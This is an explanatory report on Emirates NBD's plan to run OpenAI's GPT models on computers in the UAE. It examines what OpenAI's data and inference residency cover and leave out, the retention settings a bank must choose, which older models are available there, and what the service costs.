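# Emirates NBD's plan to run OpenAI's GPT models on computers in the UAE

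## What Emirates NBD and OpenAI announced

On 19 October 2026, Emirates NBD, the largest bank in Dubai, and OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, announced that the bank will use OpenAI's GPT models on computers inside the United Arab Emirates (UAE). GPT models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, take in text, such as a question or a document, and write text in reply. Gulf News, a Dubai newspaper, and the two companies say Emirates NBD will be the first bank in the Middle East and North Africa to run these models on computers in its own country.

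According to the announcement, Emirates NBD plans to use the models with customers, in risk and compliance work, in document-heavy processes and to help staff. It also plans to connect them to its own systems and data. Neither company said when any of this will start.

### The bank and OpenAI's business service

In its results for the first nine months of 2026, Emirates NBD reported total assets of AED 1.38 trillion (about $376 billion), deposits of AED 935 billion and gross loans of AED 833 billion, according to *Emirates NBD posts AED19.3 billion profit in nine months* (2026) by WAM, the UAE's state news agency. The Government of Dubai indirectly owns 56% of the bank, according to *EmiratesNBD*, a U.S.-UAE Business Council company profile with figures from September 2025. At that time the bank had more than 9 million active customers in 12 countries. Its core markets were the UAE, Saudi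 Arabia and Egypt, and it owned DenizBank, a Turkish bank with operations in Austria, Germany and Bahrain.

The customer count is out of date because the group completed its purchase of RBL Bank, an Indian lender, in June 2026. Emirates NBD (2026) reported in its half-year results that the purchase added AED 74 billion in assets. The group has also agreed to buy HSBC's retail business in Egypt. A good part of its business is therefore outside the UAE, under other countries' data rules, and the announcement does not specify whether the foreign subsidiaries will use the UAE-run models.

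OpenAI sells its models to companies in two main forms. One is ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of the chat program for a company's staff. The other is the API (application programming interface), through which a company's own software sends requests to a model and gets answers back. OpenAI reported more than a million business customers in *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide* (2025). It doesn't train its models on what these customers send unless they opt in.

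The announcement doesn't name the product that Emirates NBD will use. The plan to connect the models to internal systems suggests the API, and the plan to raise staff productivity would fit ChatGPT Enterprise, so the bank may well use both. OpenAI had already taken part in a summit on generative AI that Emirates NBD held in Dubai in 2025.

### What happens when a bank sends a request to a model

A GPT model is a very large file of numbers. Training, which is long and expensive, sets those numbers. Inference uses the finished model to answer requests and doesn't change them. The October announcement concerns only inference. It doesn't mean that anyone trained a GPT model in the UAE, or that the bank will have its own model.

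Suppose a customer asks in the bank's app why a card payment failed in Istanbul. (The example is invented; the bank hasn't described any specific service.) With a model behind the app, the steps would run roughly like this:

1. The bank's software looks up the card and finds that the customer had reached a daily spending limit.
2. The software combines the customer's question, the relevant part of the card record and some instructions from the bank into one piece of text, called a prompt.
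3. It sends the prompt through the API to the computers that hold the model.
4. Those computers carry out the inference. They use GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that can do a great many multiplications at once. The model produces its answer a word or part of a word at a time, and each piece takes a fresh round of calculation over the prompt and the answer so far.
5. The answer goes back through the API to the bank's software, which can check it before the customer sees it.

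The prompt in this example contains bank data about an identifiable person. OpenAI encrypts customer content both when it stores it and when it sends it over a network, but in ordinary operation a GPU has to work on the unencrypted content. If the GPUs are in Europe, the customer's card record travels to Europe for processing, even if every saved copy stays in the UAE. Local storage and local inference are therefore separate promises, and OpenAI made them to its UAE customers at different times:

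- In November 2025 OpenAI listed the UAE among ten markets where eligible business customers could have their content stored in the region. OpenAI calls this data residency. (Al Bayan, an Arabic-language newspaper in Dubai, dates the UAE option slightly earlier, to September 2025.)
- In August 2026 OpenAI added inference residency, a commitment to do the GPU work on customer content inside the country. According to Al Bayan's *«أوبن إيه آي» توفر حلول «استضافة الاستدلال» في الإمارات*, the UAE became one of only three places where OpenAI offered this, with the United States and Europe. The offer covered eligible customers of the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, the version for universities and schools.
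- In October 2026 Emirates NBD and OpenAI announced their collaboration.

Emirates NBD will probably be a customer of OpenAI's general UAE service. OpenAI had been offering UAE inference to eligible customers for about two months when the bank signed up. The Arabic text of the announcement, which Al Bayan carried on 19 October, describes local infrastructure dedicated to inference but doesn't say it is dedicated to the bank. It also quotes an OpenAI manager referring to the UAE inference environment as OpenAI's own. Nothing in the announcement suggests that there will be GPUs in the bank's own buildings.

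### The four planned uses

The first area is customer engagement on digital channels, which for a bank are mainly its app, website and chat services. The card example above would belong here. One stated aim is greater personalisation, so the bank presumably wants answers and offers based on what it knows about each customer.

The second area is risk and compliance. The announcement mentions advanced analytics and lists stronger risk monitoring and financial crime controls among the expected benefits. Banks have to look for signs of money laundering and fraud, and much of that work is reading transaction histories, company records and notes on earlier cases. A language model could summarise this material for an investigator. It could also be given a much more consequential task, such as selecting which cases an investigator sees. The announcement is too general to tell which of these the bank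 has in mind.

The bank also plans to automate what the release calls knowledge-intensive workflows. The phrase usually refers to office work in which people read, compare and write documents, such as checking a company's papers before opening an account. The last area, employee productivity, overlaps with this. The difference is probably that a productivity tool helps an employee do the work, while an automated workflow does some of the steps itself and may involve an employee only for exceptions.

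In all four areas, much depends on Emirates NBD's plan to connect the models to its internal systems, APIs and enterprise data. (These APIs are the ones the bank's own programs use to communicate, not the API that OpenAI sells.) Without such connections, a model can draw on only its training material and whatever an employee pastes into it. It could explain why card payments fail in general, but not why a particular customer's payment failed. With the connections, the bank's software can put current records into the prompt. If the bank allows it, the software can also act on the model's output, for example by raising a card's spending limit. Changing a record carries very different risks from reading one, and the companies haven't said whether the models will be able to do both.

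### The reasons the two companies gave

Miguel Rio-Tinto, the bank's Group Chief Digital and Information Officer, presented the agreement as a way to build advanced AI into the bank's operating model. "AI is not an experiment for us," he said in the announcement. He added that running the models locally lets the bank move quickly while meeting its governance, security and regulatory standards. He told Hancock (2026), in the Fortune article *How AI Is Transforming Dubai’s Banking Sector*, that the newest models make it possible to automate work in customer service, internal processes and staff support that could not be automated before, and that AI will largely determine how banks compete.

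Farouk El Hamzawi, who heads OpenAI's business with companies in the Middle East and North Africa, said that Emirates NBD was setting a benchmark for other financial institutions. Five weeks before the announcement, in Al Bayan's interview *«أوبن أيه آي»: دول الخليج تتبنى نهجاً يقوم على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, he said that local storage had been a basic condition for doing business with heavily regulated organisations, but many also needed inference to happen in the country. Using a bank as an example, he said that in-country deployment keeps data processing within UAE jurisdiction, lets the bank meet local rules, delivers answers faster, and runs the work within enterprise-grade security.

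The first two of these matter most. Running the models locally does reduce delay, but probably not by much. A network round trip from Dubai to a European data centre takes about a tenth of a second, which a caller might notice in a voice conversation but which hardly matters when a model needs several seconds to write a long answer. Good security doesn't depend on which country the computers are in. Regulation is therefore the main reason for wanting local inference in particular. The announcement also gives this reason, stating that in-country inference supports local requirements on data residency, privacy and operational resilience.

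There is a gap between Rio-Tinto's argument and El Hamzawi's, though. A bank could also keep inference in the country by downloading an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its numerical parameters, and running it on its own machines. Emirates NBD must prefer OpenAI's service because it thinks GPT models are better for its purposes, easier to operate, or both. That is plausible, but the companies published no comparison.

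The announcement also cites the UAE's National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031 and calls the collaboration a milestone for "sovereign AI" in the country's financial sector. People use that term loosely for AI over which a country has some kind of control. The only kind of control the announcement describes is that the computers are in the UAE.

### What the companies did not disclose

Neither Gulf News's report nor the Arabic text in Al Bayan contains the following:

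- The model versions. "GPT" is the name of a whole family of models, which differ in ability, speed and price.
- Any start date, or the order in which the four areas will get the models.
- The cost, the length of the contract, or whether the bank has promised to buy a minimum amount.
- Performance targets. The bank expects faster development and higher productivity but attached no numbers to either, so outsiders will have no agreed yardstick for judging the results later.
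- The technical controls: what data the models may read, whether they may take actions, which answers an employee must check, and what the bank will do when the service is down.
- The operator of the data centre that will do the inference.

The texts also don't mention any approval from the Central Bank of the UAE, which supervises the country's banks. El Hamzawi claims only that OpenAI's service can help the bank meet its regulatory duties, not that the regulator has examined and accepted this set-up.

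Many of these omissions are normal for such announcements. Two weeks later, the oil company Adnoc, the investor Mubadala and the Abu Dhabi government signed agreements with OpenAI and also withheld the financial terms and most of the timetable, according to EnterpriseAM's *Abu Dhabi puts OpenAI on the payroll* (2026). Those agreements were still somewhat more concrete than that of Emirates NBD, which named no partner or pilot. Adnoc named Inception42 as its local partner for using GPT models on UAE-based computers, and the Abu Dhabi government was already running a pilot for food-import approvals.

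### Whether anything has gone live

As of early December 2026, there was no clear public sign that Emirates NBD had started running a service on the UAE-run models. In an article of 11 November, Hancock writes that the bank became the first in the region "to deploy" the models in October, but then that it "plans" to integrate them into its operations. The second description fits the announcement better. Hancock also reports that the bank has more than 150 AI initiatives, 65 of them in production, but does not link any of the 65 to models run in the UAE.

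Hancock reports that the bank is already using an advanced OpenAI model to look for weaknesses in its own systems, in response to a rise in critical software flaws. Rio-Tinto told her that the number the bank has to evaluate had grown from about 1,000 a month in early 2025 to around 15,000 in October 2026, as AI models got better at finding them. Security testing isn't among the four areas in the announcement, and Hancock doesn't say that this model runs in the UAE.

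The bank's other news in November was about different tools. It launched AI-written market commentary for some of its investment customers, built with a company called Bridgewise, according to The Paypers' *Emirates NBD adds Bridgewise AI market insights to ENBD X* (2026). On 19 November the bank won industry awards for three AI systems already in service: one that processes customers' documents, one that helps its programmers and one that handles spoken requests. WAM's *Emirates NBD earns triple awards at Global AI Innovation Awards 2026* (2026) doesn't identify which models they use.

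Those three systems do roughly the kinds of work that the October announcement describes for customer service, documents and staff. The bank could therefore switch an existing tool to a GPT model run in the UAE without launching anything customers would recognise as new, so the lack of news is only weak evidence that it hasn't started.

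## What stays inside the UAE when a request is processed

OpenAI has committed to storing UAE customers' data and running its models for them inside the UAE. But a request also passes through several other computers before and after a model processes it, and OpenAI's standard terms allow some of those computers to be abroad.

### Data residency and inference residency

Data residency is OpenAI's commitment to keep customer content "at rest" in a region the customer chooses, according to the company's help page *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT*, revised in late November 2026. Data is at rest when a service has saved it, for example in a chat history or as an uploaded file. The commitment also covers backups.

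Inference residency keeps GPU work in the region. This work is mostly generating answers, but it also includes turning documents into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that let software search by meaning. ChatGPT customers can have inference residency only in a region where they already have data residency. OpenAI's API offers both options too, but its documentation calls inference residency "regional processing".

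Both commitments apply only to customer content, which is the prompts, files and answers that the customer's people put into the service or get out of it. System data, such as account details, bills and usage figures, isn't covered. OpenAI uses this data to run the service, and it contains no customer content.

A service can store data in a region without processing it there. Suppose a bank in Singapore uses the API with Singapore as its region, where OpenAI offers storage but not processing. When an employee asks for a summary of a loan file, the text may go to GPUs in another country, where a model processes it. OpenAI keeps anything it saves for the longer term in Singapore, but it reserves the right to store the content abroad temporarily in such cases. The bank has data residency, but it can't tell its regulator in which country the model processed the loan file.

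UAE customers were in the same position until August 2026. When they first got local storage, OpenAI offered inference residency (processing requests within a chosen region) only in the United States, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI now lets enterprises choose where to host their data*.

### One request, step by step

A compliance officer at a UAE bank might want a one-page summary of a 30-page PDF containing a corporate customer's ownership papers. She could upload the file to ChatGPT Enterprise, in a workspace with both kinds of UAE residency, or use a tool built by the bank's programmers that sends the file to the UAE region of the API. The table shows what OpenAI's standard terms provided for each route in November 2026. "Unspecified" means that OpenAI makes no clear commitment either way in its documents.

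| Step | ChatGPT Enterprise | API, UAE region |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Allowed outside the UAE | The bank can check staff identity itself; OpenAI's account data is allowed outside |
| Decryption on arrival | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| Routing | Allowed outside | Unspecified |
| Text extraction from the PDF | Allowed outside | Unspecified |
| GPU inference | Guaranteed in the UAE | Guaranteed in the UAE for supported services and models |
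| Caching | Unspecified | On the GPU machine, so in the UAE |
| Storage of files and answers | Guaranteed in the UAE | Guaranteed in the UAE, if the service needs to save anything |
| Abuse monitoring | Unspecified | Content stays out of the logs, with exceptions; location unspecified |
| Deletion | Temporary copies allowed outside, with no fixed time limit | Depends on the service and the retention setting |

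The login is the least worrying of the steps that can happen abroad because it involves an employee's data but no customer data.

OpenAI does not promise that a document sent to its API's UAE address will be decrypted inside the UAE. The document is encrypted in transit with a standard called TLS, according to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, and a computer must decrypt it before it can be processed. OpenAI receives its traffic through Cloudflare, an American company with data centres around the world. The API has a separate internet address for each region, and OpenAI does promise decryption within the region for the American and European addresses.

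OpenAI publishes a list of sub-processors, the outside companies that handle customer data on its behalf. In the July 2026 version, OpenAI states that Cloudflare processes data at the data centre closest to the end user. For an officer in Dubai, that is probably one in the UAE, but networks of this kind usually send traffic to another data centre when the nearest one fails. The omission may only mean that OpenAI hasn't updated its documents for the newest of its three processing regions. A bank that has to prove that readable customer data never leaves the country would still want the promise in its contract.

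Text extraction is the largest gap in inference residency. A PDF describes how pages should look, so software has to extract the words before a language model can use them. That software runs on CPUs, the ordinary processors found in any computer, and inference residency doesn't cover all CPU work. OpenAI lists extracting text from PDF and Word files, routing requests, and coordinating steps between services as examples of work that may happen outside the region. So if the officer uploads her file to ChatGPT, a computer in another country may process the whole document, including the owners' names and passport numbers, and send the plain text back to a GPU in the UAE. OpenAI says it automatically deletes the data it holds abroad for this work once the data is no longer necessary, but it gives no time limit.

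OpenAI doesn't say in its API documentation where extraction takes place. But with the API, the bank can use its own tool to extract the text on its own machines and send OpenAI only that text. In ChatGPT, the officer would have to paste the text in herself.

Inference is the step that OpenAI most clearly commits to doing in the UAE. In ChatGPT, however, a change to the inference setting applies only to new conversations. If the officer continued a conversation she had begun before the bank switched on UAE inference, the setting would not cover her new messages.

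As a model processes a prompt, it calculates intermediate results for each piece of text. The service can cache these results and reuse them when a later request begins with the same text, which is faster and cheaper. OpenAI says in its guide to prompt caching that it may keep them in encrypted form on the GPU machine for up to 24 hours. The cached results are numbers calculated from the original words, so a cautious bank would treat them as customer data.

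A 30-page document is well above the minimum length for caching, which is 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 English words) on recent models. Customers can't clear the cache by hand, but on those models the bank's programmers can use a setting to keep a request out of it. The cache is stored with the GPUs, so it should be in the UAE, and OpenAI says that its systems cannot reuse a cache from one processing region in another.

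After that, ChatGPT saves the PDF, the question and the summary in the officer's history, which is stored in the UAE. Depending on the retention settings, the API can instead return the summary to the bank's tool and save nothing, so that the only lasting copy is in the bank's own records.

### The conditions for using the UAE region of the API

By default, OpenAI logs how customers use the API so that it can detect misuse. The logs may contain prompts and answers, and OpenAI normally keeps them for up to 30 days. A bank that wants the UAE region has to change this arrangement first. It must:

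- get OpenAI's approval to keep its content out of the logs, and sign a contract change called a Modified Retention amendment, as customers must for every region except the United States;
- get an additional approval that OpenAI requires only for the UAE, with no published criteria;
- switch on either Modified Abuse Monitoring or Zero Data Retention.

OpenAI doesn't explain the first condition, but the likely reason is that its storage commitment for the API covers content that a service has to save to work. A service can work without an abuse log, so content in the logs might otherwise be stored outside the chosen region.

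Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps prompts and answers out of the abuse logs but does not affect features that save data. The Responses service, one of the API's two main services for sending requests to a model, still stores each response for at least 30 days by default. Zero Data Retention also keeps prompts and answers out of the abuse logs, and it blocks that storage even if the bank's software is set to use it. It looks like the better choice for a summary tool, since the bank will keep its own copy of the summary anyway.

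Despite its name, Zero Data Retention doesn't change how several services designed to store data work. If the bank's tool uploads the officer's PDF to OpenAI's file service, the copy stays there until someone deletes it or it reaches a preset expiry date. If the tool sends the PDF inside the request, the main text services don't keep it. The 24-hour cache can operate under either setting.

Processing images in the UAE region requires an "enhanced" version of one of the two settings, and the bank needs separate approval to use it. The bank would probably need this version, because much of a compliance file consists of photographed passports and scanned certificates.

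OpenAI also reserves three exceptions to both settings:

1. It scans images and files for child sexual abuse material, and keeps flagged images for a person to review. In OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company explains that the law requires it to report such material.
2. It can declare a particular model ineligible for the two settings for a particular customer. It then keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on infrastructure that it manages, and no person reviews the content unless the law requires it. OpenAI calls this Private Retention with Private Safety Processing.
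3. It can do the same where this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Under this exception, Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep content that its automatic classifiers flag, and its staff may read it.

OpenAI promises advance written notice for the second and third exceptions but doesn't specify the country where it would keep the content. A bank's financial crime team has an unusual reason to care about the third exception, because its ordinary prompts often describe fraud and money laundering, and a classifier might mistake some of these investigations for planning a crime. There is no public evidence on how often that happens.

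The exceptions could also affect whether the bank can use a model in the UAE at all. OpenAI accepts customers under either of the two retention arrangements for its European region, but lists only Modified Abuse Monitoring and Zero Data Retention for the UAE. Read literally, this means the bank could no longer use a model through the UAE region if OpenAI declared it ineligible for those settings, though OpenAI may well handle such a case differently in practice.

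OpenAI is also changing how it detects misuse under Zero Data Retention. Until now its automated checks have judged each request separately, so they miss harmful projects split into many innocent-looking requests. Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed in August 2026, looks for patterns across related requests. Under Zero Data Retention, the content stays in storage the customer controls, and OpenAI receives a signal with the type and severity of the problem. This would let a bank keep its documents away from OpenAI's staff, but an automated system would still have to read them, and OpenAI didn't specify in the announcement where that system would run for a UAE customer.

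### Services and data outside the commitment

In a batch job, a customer submits a large file of requests at once and collects the answers later. A bank might use one to review ten thousand customer files overnight. In November 2026, OpenAI listed storage in the UAE for batch jobs but no processing there, while the American and European regions had both. The bank could therefore choose the UAE region, see that it supports batch jobs, and still have a model abroad read all ten thousand files. To keep the processing in the country, it could send the files one at a time through OpenAI's Chat Completions service, which OpenAI lists as processed in the UAE for certain models.

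Speech has the same limit. OpenAI's UAE region handles audio and voice data, but it offers only storage for the API services that transcribe, translate and produce speech. If the bank sent recordings of customer calls for transcription, they might go to GPUs in another country. The bank might plausibly do this, since it already has an AI system that handles spoken requests. It could instead turn speech into text with other software in the UAE and send OpenAI the text.

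OpenAI's Decisions service is also available through the UAE address, but OpenAI offers regional processing for it only in the United States and Europe. OpenAI warns in its documentation that a service's availability in a region doesn't mean inference happens there. GPT-Live, a service for live sessions, supports data residency only in those two regions. The documentation covers 26 services and features, so the bank's programmers have to check each one they use.

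A bank also has to check how it set up data residency. OpenAI applies residency to each project separately, so a customer can have some projects with a region and others without. OpenAI can process a request anywhere if it comes from a project without a region and is sent to the API's general address. A bank with dozens of AI tools could have most of them running in the UAE and one elsewhere because a programmer copied the wrong address.

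Data can also leave through web search. If the officer asks ChatGPT to look for news about the owners named in her PDF, ChatGPT may send their names to an outside search provider, which handles them under its own terms. The model then reads the results on a GPU in the UAE, but the names have already left OpenAI's systems, and the provider may be able to infer that someone is looking into these people. OpenAI doesn't offer its own offline search index under UAE inference residency, so the bank's administrators have to either allow outside search or turn search off.

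Other outside tools raise the same problem, because OpenAI's residency commitments don't cover third-party apps or servers. Emirates NBD plans to connect the models to its own systems, which is safer, since the bank decides where those systems are. But it still matters who runs the software that connects them. In the earlier example of the failed card payment, the bank's own program looked up the record and wrote the prompt, so that work stayed on the bank's machines. If ChatGPT looks up the record instead, OpenAI's software coordinates the steps, which is part of the CPU work that OpenAI may do outside the UAE.

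Content can also leave the UAE because the bank's own staff or computers are abroad, and OpenAI excludes this from its commitment. If the officer opens the summary on a business trip to Istanbul, the summary is sent there. The same would apply to employees of the bank's foreign subsidiaries if they used the UAE service.

The distinction between customer content and system data is mostly clear, with a few exceptions. One is the schema, a template that a programmer writes to tell the model how to lay out its answer, perhaps with fields for a company's name, its owners and a risk rating. OpenAI treats the template as system data and the completed answer as customer content, so the residency commitment would not cover a real customer's name if a programmer put it in the template. OpenAI also classes support requests as system data, which it defines as containing no customer content, so it is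 unclear what protection applies when an engineer pastes a failed prompt into a support request.

### The "closed regional loop"

OpenAI's El Hamzawi said that inference residency in the UAE "creates a closed regional loop for both data storage and processing", according to Fast Company Middle East's *The Gulf’s AI maturity test, according to OpenAI*. That description is fair for saved content and GPU processing, but too broad for the officer's PDF in ChatGPT, which may go abroad for text extraction between storage and GPU processing.

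Some press coverage gave the same impression. Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users* said that prompts, files and conversations would be processed exclusively on GPUs inside the UAE. The article is right about the GPU processing, but not all processing happens on GPUs.

El Hamzawi was more careful at the launch in August. Al Bayan quoted him as calling the service a step towards wider "compute residency" in the UAE, which implies that some of the computing was not yet local. OpenAI's help page has consistently allowed for some processing outside the region. On 31 August it stated that "non-GPU processing may still occur globally", and around the time of Emirates NBD's announcement it stated that inference residency "does not confine all processing to the region". The November version answers "No" to the question of whether all processing stays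 in the region. It advises customers who need stricter controls to ask about compute residency, for which OpenAI is still developing its plans.

Until October, OpenAI described its GPU commitment as a guarantee on its help page. By late November it had dropped that word, which was probably just editing, as the commitment otherwise reads much the same. OpenAI can rewrite the help page at any time, so the page is weak protection for a bank, and the terms that bind the company are in the contract.

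Emirates NBD's contract and configuration are not public, so it is unknown which retention setting the bank will use, whether it will extract text from documents on its own machines, and whether its staff will have web search. The bank is large and OpenAI presents it as a model for the industry, so it may also have obtained better terms than the standard ones, such as a written promise that decryption and text extraction happen in the UAE.

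## Which GPT models run inside the UAE, and whether the bank is the first

OpenAI runs only some of its models in the UAE, and those have been months older than the ones its American and European customers could use. Neither OpenAI nor Emirates NBD has named the models the bank will get. If the bank uses OpenAI's standard UAE service, it can choose only from the models on OpenAI's list for the UAE, which changed at least twice between the end of August and late November 2026.

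### The models on offer

The number in a GPT model's name gives its generation, so GPT-5.6 is newer than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 comes in three versions: Luna is the cheapest, Terra is in the middle and Sol is the most powerful. With GPT-6, OpenAI added Astra, a stronger and more expensive model than Sol.

The table follows successive versions of OpenAI's help page and API documentation. The last column lists newer models that OpenAI was selling to customers who didn't need inference in the UAE.

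| Date in 2026 | ChatGPT with UAE inference | API with UAE inference | Newer models on sale elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 |
| 31 August | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 |
| About 21 October | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna | Not stated | GPT-5.6 Terra and Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol |
| About 24 November | GPT-5.6 family | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra |

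OpenAI's help page listed UAE inference about two months before the public launch in August, as the June row shows. At the launch, tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* noted that the service did not support the GPT-5.6 family.

The API entry in the last row comes from OpenAI's documentation of 23 November, which had listed the same three models on 6 November. So by late November a bank employee could use GPT-5.6 Sol running in the UAE through ChatGPT, but the bank's programmers, who would build any service for customers, could not use it there through the API. This may be because OpenAI updated one page before the other.

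OpenAI's help page put no limits on the models that American and European customers could use with local inference. According to the more detailed API documentation, OpenAI offers GPT-6.1 Sol with data residency only in the United States and Europe, so a UAE bank can't use that model even if it only needs its data stored locally. GPT-6 Astra is available with American residency, but its status in Europe is less clear because OpenAI omits it from one list of models that support European residency. GPT-6.2 Astra was on OpenAI's price list by 21 November but not yet on the residency list for any region. American and European banks that insist on local processing therefore also have to wait for some models.

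Gulf News' *Emirates NBD taps OpenAI's UAE infrastructure* reported that running models inside the country lets banks adopt "frontier AI at scale". "Frontier" normally refers to the most capable models available. In October that meant GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did not run in the UAE.

### How old the UAE models were

OpenAI's version of GPT-5.2 is dated 11 December 2025. On 31 August 2026, when it was almost nine months old, it was still the only model with inference in the UAE.

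That figure is the model's age. OpenAI took less time than that to install it, since GPT-5.2 was on the UAE list by June. GPT-5.5 gives a better idea of the delay, because UAE customers waited between four and six months for it. Its version is dated 23 April. It was still missing from the UAE list on 31 August, 130 days later, and OpenAI had added it by about 21 October, 181 days after the version date.

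The gap for ChatGPT has since narrowed. GPT-5.6 was on sale by 30 July, so it was at least 117 days old when the whole family appeared on the UAE list in late November. The API is further behind. Its strongest UAE model on 23 November was probably GPT-5.5, then exactly seven months old. GPT-6.1 Sol had not reached the UAE 55 days after its release on 29 September (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*). Nor had GPT-6 Astra, 81 days after OpenAI began releasing it to selected customers on 3 September (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026, *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*).

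OpenAI hasn't explained the delay, but a likely cause is a shortage of local GPUs. A large model fills the memory of several GPUs, and OpenAI needs many copies to serve many customers at once, so each model it adds to a region takes up GPUs that could run another model.

### What the gap means for the bank's work

GPT-5.6 Luna is newer than GPT-5.5 but small. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* describes it as a model for high-volume work where cost matters, roughly equivalent to the "nano" tier of earlier GPT-5 families. A bank that wants the UAE API has to choose between this cheap, recent model and a larger one from April.

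For many bank tasks, either would probably do. In the earlier example of the failed card payment, the bank's software had already found the cause, so the model only had to explain it politely. OpenAI says its cheaper models make work such as large-scale document analysis and sorting customer interactions economical. Luna accepts up to 922,000 tokens at once, or around 690,000 English words, far more than the compliance officer's 30-page PDF. Its training material ends in February 2026, but this matters little if the bank puts current records into the prompt.

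The gap matters more in tasks with many dependent steps. Suppose a model has to trace a company's owners through several documents, compare each name with a register and enter the results in the bank's case system, and that this takes 20 steps. If it gets each step right 95% of the time, and one mistake spoils the result, it completes the whole task correctly only about 36% of the time. At 98% per step, it succeeds about 67% of the time. (The percentages are invented, but they show why a modest improvement in a model can decide whether automation is worthwhile.)

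OpenAI's newer models have improved most visibly at this kind of work. Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* reported these results for GPT-6.1 Sol:

- On OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, it scored seven percentage points higher than GPT-6 Sol and 2.1 points lower than GPT-6 Astra.
- On GDP.pdf, a test of complex tasks with documents, it came close to Astra at about a fifth of the cost.
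- On DeepSWE v1.1, a programming test, it matched Astra and beat GPT-6 Sol by 6.4 points.
- On deliberately difficult questions, with the model set to reason only briefly, factual errors fell from 11.4% to 7.7%.

These figures compare GPT-6.1 Sol with other models that the UAE doesn't have, so they don't measure the gap that Emirates NBD faces. GPT-6 Sol is newer than anything on the UAE list, so the gap between GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.5 or Luna is probably larger than the gap between GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.5 on GeneBench, but that is a genomics and biology test and is weak evidence of how well the models read loan files.

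The bank could avoid the gap most easily in programming. Emirates NBD's AI coding platform supports more than 2,500 engineers and architects, according to WAM, and source code doesn't normally contain customer data. The bank might therefore let its engineers use GPT-6.1 Sol hosted abroad and keep the UAE models for customers' records. It may already use a model hosted abroad for security. If the advanced OpenAI model that searches the bank's systems for weaknesses belongs to the GPT-6 generation, it can't be running on OpenAI's standard UAE service.

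It is unclear from OpenAI's documentation whether a request for GPT-5.6 Terra sent to the UAE address would fail or go to GPUs in another country. The bank would be safer if its own software blocked every model that isn't on the UAE list.

### Features missing from the UAE version of ChatGPT

UAE inference also leaves ChatGPT with fewer features. In the late November version of its help page, OpenAI excluded the following:

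- Workspace agents. An agent is a model set up to carry out a task in several steps, using tools such as a company's software.
- Dots, which are personal agents that stay on and act for the user. OpenAI can store a dot's long-term data in the UAE, but it offers local inference for dots only in the United States and Europe.
- GPT-Live, for live voice sessions. The older Advanced Voice still works if the company's workspace has it.
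- Improved memory, although ChatGPT can still use standard saved memories.
- Internal search (the offline index mentioned earlier).

On 31 August and in October, OpenAI's list of exclusions also included image generation and ChatGPT Work, a part of the product separate from ordinary chat. Both were off the list by late November, so UAE customers can presumably use them now. To get local inference in the UAE, a company also has to buy ChatGPT Enterprise directly from OpenAI, because workspaces bought through Amazon's AWS Marketplace can have local inference only in the United States.

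The lack of agents is the most important limitation for Emirates NBD, which wants to automate whole workflows. The bank has plenty of engineers, who could build their own agents with the API. But they would be working with GPT-5.5 or Luna, and employees who can't program would have to wait for the engineers.

### The 10% surcharge

OpenAI charges 10% more for regional processing through its API for models released on or after 5 March 2026. The surcharge applies to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna but not to GPT-5.2, which was released earlier.

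OpenAI charges by the token, with separate rates for the text a model reads (input) and writes (output). Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) lists Luna at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. GPT-5.5 cost $5 and $30 at launch, according to gentic.news' *OpenAI GPT-5.5 Pricing Doubles to $5/$30 per 1M Tokens*. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 and $10.

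If the bank wanted summaries of 10,000 files of 30 pages each, each file might come to 20,000 tokens, and the model might write 2,000 tokens per file, including its reasoning. The job would use 200 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens. With Luna, at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, the input would cost $40 and the output $24, for a total of $64. The surcharge would add $6.40.

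| Model and place of processing | Basic price | 10% surcharge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, UAE | $64 | $6.40 | $70.40 |
| GPT-5.5, UAE | $1,600 | $160 | $1,760 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, United States or Europe | $600 | $60 | $660 |

The surcharge is a small part of the cost of local processing. Having to use older models would cost the bank more, because OpenAI's prices have been falling as its models improve. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes that model as nearly matching GPT-6 Astra in coding, computer use and professional work, yet in this example it costs less than half as much as GPT-5.5. The difference would be smaller if OpenAI has cut the price of GPT-5.5 since April, or if GPT-6.1 Sol needs more tokens for the same job.

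Even GPT-5.5 would cost only about 18 cents per file, far less than paying an employee to read 30 pages, so price is unlikely to determine whether the bank runs the models in the UAE for such work. Price could matter more for agents, which may call a model dozens of times for one task. Emirates NBD may have negotiated a discount.

ChatGPT Enterprise includes data residency without such a surcharge, and the help page mentions no separate charge for inference residency.

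### Whether Emirates NBD is the first

The claim that Emirates NBD will be the first bank in the Middle East and North Africa to run GPT models locally is a prediction. If the bank hasn't started, another could do so first.

The claim is plausible for OpenAI's own service. In November 2026 the UAE was still the only MENA market where OpenAI offered local inference, so a Saudi or Egyptian bank could not have used the service to run GPT models in its own country. Being first in MENA therefore means little more here than being first in the UAE. When OpenAI introduced local storage in the UAE in November 2025, it named several customers, including the technology group G42, the investor Mubadala and the payments company Tabby. None was a bank, according to Middle East AI News. But OpenAI hasn't published a full customer list, and another bank could have signed up after June without announcing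 it.

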